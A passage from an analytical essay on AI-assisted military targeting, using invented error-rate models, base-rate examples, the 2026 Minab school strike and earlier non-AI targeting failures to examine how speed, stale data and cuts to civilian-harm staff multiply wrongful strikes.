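All the inputs in the table are invented, although the 10 per cent matches the rate reported for Lavender. The last two columns give the civilian deaths if strikes kill an average of 0.5 or 5 bystanders each, respectively.

| What changes | Nominations | Share wrong | Errors missed | Wrongful strikes | Deaths at 0.5 | Deaths at 5 |
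|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1,000 | 10% | 30% | 30 | 495 | 4,680 |
| Commanders demand three times as many targets | 3,000 | 10% | 30% | 90 | 1,485 | 14,040 |
| A lower score is enough | 2,000 | 20% | 30% | 120 | 980 | 8,720 |
| Officers have less time for review | 1,000 | 10% | 80% | 80 | 570 | 4,980 |
| Officers have more time for review | 1,000 | 10% | 10% | 10 | 465 | 4,560 |

Lowering the score required for listing makes the list longer and also raises the share of civilians on it, because the people added are weaker cases. In this example, civilians make up 30 per cent of the second thousand people and 20 per cent of the whole list. A force that lowers the score and also shortens the review carries out 320 wrongful strikes, almost eleven times as many as before. Different officers could make the two changes, and each might consider the effect of their own change tolerable.

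The table also suggests that arguments about Lavender's 10 per cent error rate can miss the larger problem. At five bystanders per strike, a perfect program that nominated only the 900 militants would save 180 of the 4,680 civilians. Going back to half a bystander per strike would save 4,185 of them without any improvement in the software. (A limit of 20 is a ceiling, so the average could be much lower.)

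A force can lower its reported error rate without sparing anyone by widening its definition of a target. Suppose that a list of 1,000 targets includes 100 civilians, 40 of them traffic policemen, and the force decides that every policeman is a militant. Its official error rate falls from 10 to 6 per cent and its count of wrongful strikes from 30 to 18, although the same people die. The error rate therefore has to be measured against the legal definition of a target rather than the force's own.

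Nobody can fill in the formula's numbers without recording harm, although recording harm isn't itself part of the formula. If investigators visit strike sites and find that half of the errors come from one outdated list of phone numbers, the force can remove the list and halve its wrongful strikes the next month. Without those visits, the force will probably go on using the list.

Real figures are scarce. According to Pentagon data published by Bloomberg in 2024 and cited by Air Force Times, Maven identified objects correctly about 60 per cent of the time, compared with 84 per cent for human analysts. In bad conditions such as poor weather, Maven's rate fell below 30 per cent. These figures describe an older version of the software. They also can't be used directly in the formula, because failing to recognise a truck in the rain is a different error from nominating a bus as a target, and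 later checks remove some of the mistakes.

### How an accurate program can flag mostly civilians

Errors also depend on how rare militants are in the population a program searches. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that it examines a million adults, of whom 20,000 are militants. It flags 90 per cent of the militants and passes over 95 per cent of everyone else.

The program flags 18,000 militants and 49,000 civilians, who make up 5 per cent of the 980,000 civilians in the population. It classifies about 95 per cent of the population correctly, and its maker could truthfully advertise this. Yet 73 per cent of the people on the list are civilians, because civilians far outnumber militants in the population.

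A commander can make the list more reliable by requiring a higher score. Suppose the program then flags only 60 per cent of the militants but just 0.5 per cent of the civilians. The list now contains 12,000 militants and 4,900 civilians, so 29 per cent of its entries are wrong. The higher threshold also removes 6,000 militants from the list. Deciding how many civilians to put at risk to find them requires a moral and legal judgment that the program can't make.

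According to +972, the army drew its sample from people Lavender had already marked, so the reported 10 per cent is the error rate of the list and already reflects how rare militants are. Their rarity therefore doesn't imply that most of the people marked were civilians. But the figure applies only to the cutoff score and the definition of a militant in use when staff took the sample. If commanders later lowered the cutoff to get more names, as the demand for targets might tempt them to do, they needed a new sample to measure the error rate.

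### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American war with Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajarah Tayyebeh elementary school in the southern town of Minab. Airwars (2026), a group that records civilian casualties, counts at least 157 dead, most of them children. Iranian state media reported 182 dead.

The fullest account of how this happened is the Los Angeles Times's *Inside the U.S. 'kill chain' that destroyed an Iranian school* (2026), based on interviews with unnamed officials involved in the Pentagon's unpublished investigation. The school stood on land that had belonged to a base of Iran's Revolutionary Guard. Satellite images show that it had separate walls and entrances by 2017, and a 2018 picture shows a football pitch and play markings. In 2019 an American analyst recorded changes at the site, but in a system that was not connected to the main targeting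 database, which still listed the school as a military site.

Staff fed the old entry into Maven with other possible targets, and the school came out as a recommended target for the first day. Preparing target lists had taken hours in earlier conflicts, but much of that work now took several minutes. The government wanted an overwhelming attack at short notice. Some people at Central Command expected Maven to warn them about old or inconsistent information, though the officials did not know why. Palantir, which makes Maven, says that it isn't responsible for the underlying data and that there is no evidence its software was at fault.

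In March, officials told The New York Times (2026) that new technology was unlikely to have caused the error and that they thought it reflected a common human mistake. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* took the same view. By September, the investigators were describing an overreliance on AI. The two accounts are mostly compatible. People caused the original error by failing to correct the database, years before anyone used Maven to plan this war. According to the later account, some staff also trusted the software to catch an error it had apparently not been built to catch.

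The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* points out that nothing in the reporting shows an AI system deciding to attack the school. It is fairer to say that the deployment entrenched an old mistake. An old entry that should have prompted someone to check a recent picture reached reviewers as a recommendation from a modern system. The demand for more than 1,000 strikes in a day also made it likely that other old entries would go through the same hurried process.

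It is still unknown how long anyone spent on the school's file, whether any reviewer opened a recent image, or how much Maven's ranking contributed to the school's place on the first day's list. Until investigators publish these details, nobody can say how much of the blame belongs to haste and how much to trust in the software, since a staff working more slowly from the same database might still have bombed the school in April.

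Cohen (2026), in *US military hasn't conducted standard review of intelligence tied to strike*, reports that as of early July commanders had not ordered the third stage of the usual damage assessment for the Iran school strike, in which analysts examine all the intelligence. A US official replied that the independent investigation was meant to replace it. That investigation's findings may not appear soon. The Straits Times reported in October, in *Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, that advisers to Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth planned to withhold the report until after the elections at the earliest. The Pentagon said the investigation was still going on. Both houses of Congress were considering provisions to force the report's release.

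A United Nations fact-finding mission has already found reasonable grounds to believe that the United States committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack, according to Hindustan Times' *AI use, faulty intel, dated imagery*. Anzalone (2026), in *UN Report*, writes that the mission found the school to have been "intentionally targeted". The mission rejected the idea that the missiles had been aimed at the base next door and missed, but an attacker can intentionally target a building without knowing that it is a school. The mission also criticized the United States for not doing everything feasible to verify the target, which would make little sense if it thought the planners knew it was a school.

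### The same mistakes without AI

Military staff had chosen the wrong building to bomb because of old data long before Maven. In May 1999, during NATO's air campaign against Yugoslavia, American aircraft hit the Chinese embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. The planners meant to destroy a Yugoslav arms agency, but they had located it wrongly on a map, and their databases did not show that the embassy had moved to that street in 1996. An intelligence officer doubted that it was the right building and told colleagues, but the strike went ahead. The Belgrade strike had almost every element of the one at Minab, including a warning that had no effect.

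The attack on the Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz in 2015 went wrong in a different way. General John Campbell, who commanded American forces in Afghanistan, described the sequence that November. The gunship took off early, without the list of places it must not strike, and its data link then failed. The crew moved away from their usual position because they thought someone had fired a missile at them, and from there their targeting system pointed to an empty field. They looked for the nearest large building that matched the description of their target and found the hospital. When the aircraft moved back, the system pointed to the correct building, but the crew stayed with the hospital.

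A minute before firing, the crew sent the hospital's coordinates to their headquarters at Bagram. The headquarters had the no-strike list, which included the hospital, but nobody noticed the match. The attack lasted about half an hour.

Taking more time doesn't always help. In August 2021, American analysts watched a car in Kabul for about eight hours before a drone strike killed ten civilians. They believed the driver was preparing a bomb and took his ordinary errands as evidence of it.

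These cases make it hard to blame AI for stale records, lost warnings or people seeing what they expect, but they don't show that AI makes no difference. Each was a single strike, after which staff had time to ask what had gone wrong. A force that attacks 1,000 targets in a day can repeat the same error many times before it investigates the first. A Semafor article that otherwise defends the software makes this point, warning that automation could produce deadly errors at scale.

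### Using the same tools for restraint

Kunduz is also the best argument for more automation. Headquarters had two sets of coordinates that matched, and a simple program could have compared them immediately and raised an alarm. That check needs no machine learning and adds almost no work for each extra target.

It would not have saved the school in Minab unless somebody had put the school on the list. To catch an unlisted school, the software would have to check its own records for errors, for example by comparing old entries with recent pictures and flagging new walls or a playground. According to the Los Angeles Times, Palantir built similar functions after the strike, which review the intelligence on a target again and look for reasons to disqualify it. A person familiar with the work said the functions had already caught some anomalies.

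This is thin evidence that such tools can work. It comes from one unnamed person, who gave no number and didn't say whether any anomaly was a civilian building. Still, it undermines the idea that the error at Minab was unavoidable, since the company could add the check within months once somebody wanted it.

Software can also help to detect civilians. In October 2023 the Israeli military showed reporters a system that used signals from more than a million mobile phones to estimate how many people had left each part of northern Gaza. Officers could use such a map to postpone a strike on a crowded district. But +972's sources described a cruder method. A program multiplied the number of people who had lived in a building by the share of the neighbourhood's residents who remained. If ten people lived in a house and 80 per cent of the district had gone, the estimate was two, even if all ten were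 still inside. A guess like this seems more reliable because software produced it, so a tool meant to restrain an existing practice can end up entrenching it.

Nominating more targets can also cancel out the benefit of a good check. In the model, an automatic check that catches 40 per cent of the errors officers miss would cut wrongful strikes from 30 to 18. If commanders respond to the safer process by doubling nominations, wrongful strikes would rise to 36, more than before the check was introduced, even though the error rate would be lower.

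Logs can be useful during a war as well as in court afterwards. A commander could use them to stop a bad rule after its first victim, but only if someone is assigned to read them.

### The people who count civilian harm

The United States spent several years building up a staff of specialists in protecting civilians, then removed most of them. These specialists mapped the civilians around possible targets, suggested less dangerous ways to attack, and looked into reports of harm afterwards. According to ProPublica, the country had no standard framework for protecting civilians until 2022, when the Biden administration adopted a plan that grew out of work begun under the first Trump presidency.

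DoD Inspector General (2026), an evaluation published in May, tracked progress on the plan's 11 objectives and 133 actions. By February 2025 the Pentagon had mostly completed seven objectives and partly completed four. That month officials proposed major changes, and the work stalled or went backwards, although the defence secretary had announced no decision. The Pentagon stopped funding a shared database of civilian harm that was due to begin operating in October 2025. By the end of fiscal year 2025 it had not fully met any of the objectives.

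The cuts explain only part of this. The DoD Inspector General also found slow hiring and weak direction from the committee in charge, which did not name the offices responsible for each action until December 2024.

Turse (2026), in *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments*, reports that the Pentagon's Civilian Protection Center of Excellence shrank from 40 people to nine in 2025 while developing an AI assistant to speed up its assessments. Central Command cut its own team from ten to one, though Talking Points Memo reports that it refilled "a handful" of the posts for the war with Iran.

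No member of these teams reviewed the Minab site before the strike. Such reviews were not required, but the Los Angeles Times reports that they had become routine in recent years and that it is unclear whether one would have raised doubts about the site. A specialist who mapped the area from recent pictures would have had a good chance of seeing the playground, while one who started from the database might not have.

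The Pentagon has defended the changes as a reorganisation. In a statement quoted by Al Bayan, an Emirati newspaper, it said it was reassessing the work strategically and had integrated the posts directly into the operations of its combat commands. In principle this could be an improvement, because an adviser who sits with the planners can object before a strike. But that depends on having enough advisers, and most commands are reportedly left with one at most.

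The Defense Department's inspector general concluded that the department may fail to comply with its own policy on civilian harm, which federal law requires it to have. Just Security says the report shows that the Pentagon is already breaking the law, a stronger claim than the inspector general made. The under secretary for policy only partly agreed with the findings and saw no need for a plan to ensure compliance.

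The Intercept (2026) reports that as the evaluation came out, the American commander of the war with Iran said his forces had no way to corroborate reports of strikes on hospitals and schools. The database that had lost its funding could have been used for this.

Britain shows how a force without such a system can report few civilian deaths. Its defence ministry has acknowledged one civilian death from its air campaign against Islamic State in Iraq and Syria, in a drone strike in 2018, and says it has seen no evidence of others. By one estimate, the campaign killed or injured more than 4,000 fighters. Journalists and outside monitors who went to Mosul have since identified several strikes, probably British, that seem to have killed civilians. Aerial images rarely show who was inside a collapsed house, so a ministry that relies on them will detect few of the deaths there.

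Poor records of this kind can also corrupt later software. If engineers train a program on past strikes, and the files list nearly every person killed as a fighter, the program will learn to nominate people who resemble those killed. It may then score very well when tested against the same files, because the test treats the old mistakes as correct.

### Whether repetition changes what is acceptable

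Ingvild Bode and Hendrik Huelss argued in *Autonomous Weapons Systems and Changing Norms in International Relations* (2018) that this can also happen to moral and legal standards. In their view, norms come from practice as well as from treaties and public debate. When armed forces repeatedly develop and use a weapon, its ordinary use gradually sets the standard for what seems appropriate, often before anyone has discussed it openly.

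The war in Gaza offers a partial test of Bode and Huelss's argument that officers come to treat loosened practices as normal and need less and less justification for them. The account of the officer who said he had stopped checking anything but the target's sex fits the argument well, since he described a habit that grew with use. The higher limit on civilian deaths fits less well, because commanders ordered it within hours of the Hamas attack, before any new practice had time to develop.

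The later change to the limit also supports the theory. *The New York Times* found that in November 2023 the military halved, to ten, the number of civilians that officers could put at risk in strikes on junior militants who posed no immediate threat. The rules were still much looser than before the war. An emergency order may have changed what people considered strict, so that a limit of ten looked like restraint although it would have been exceptional a year earlier. Commanders may also have thought the continuing war justified the looser rules. The rules they set in the next war would be better evidence of which explanation is right.

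There is little sign that people outside the armed forces have come to accept such strikes. UN investigators called the attack on Minab a probable war crime, and The Straits Times reports that more than 70 Democratic members of Congress wrote to Hegseth about civilian deaths in Iran. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) treated the use of outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions, the standard that states set in the 1977 Protocol. The theory therefore seems to fit the working habits of a headquarters better than it fits the law or public opinion.

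The American reviews of civilian harm are a further reason to doubt that repetition alone fixes a standard in place. They too had become normal through repetition, yet they largely disappeared within a year, once senior officials stopped supporting them. A commander who wants such reviews to last would do better to make them compulsory and have the targeting software hold back any strike that lacks one. A successor would then have to abolish the check openly.
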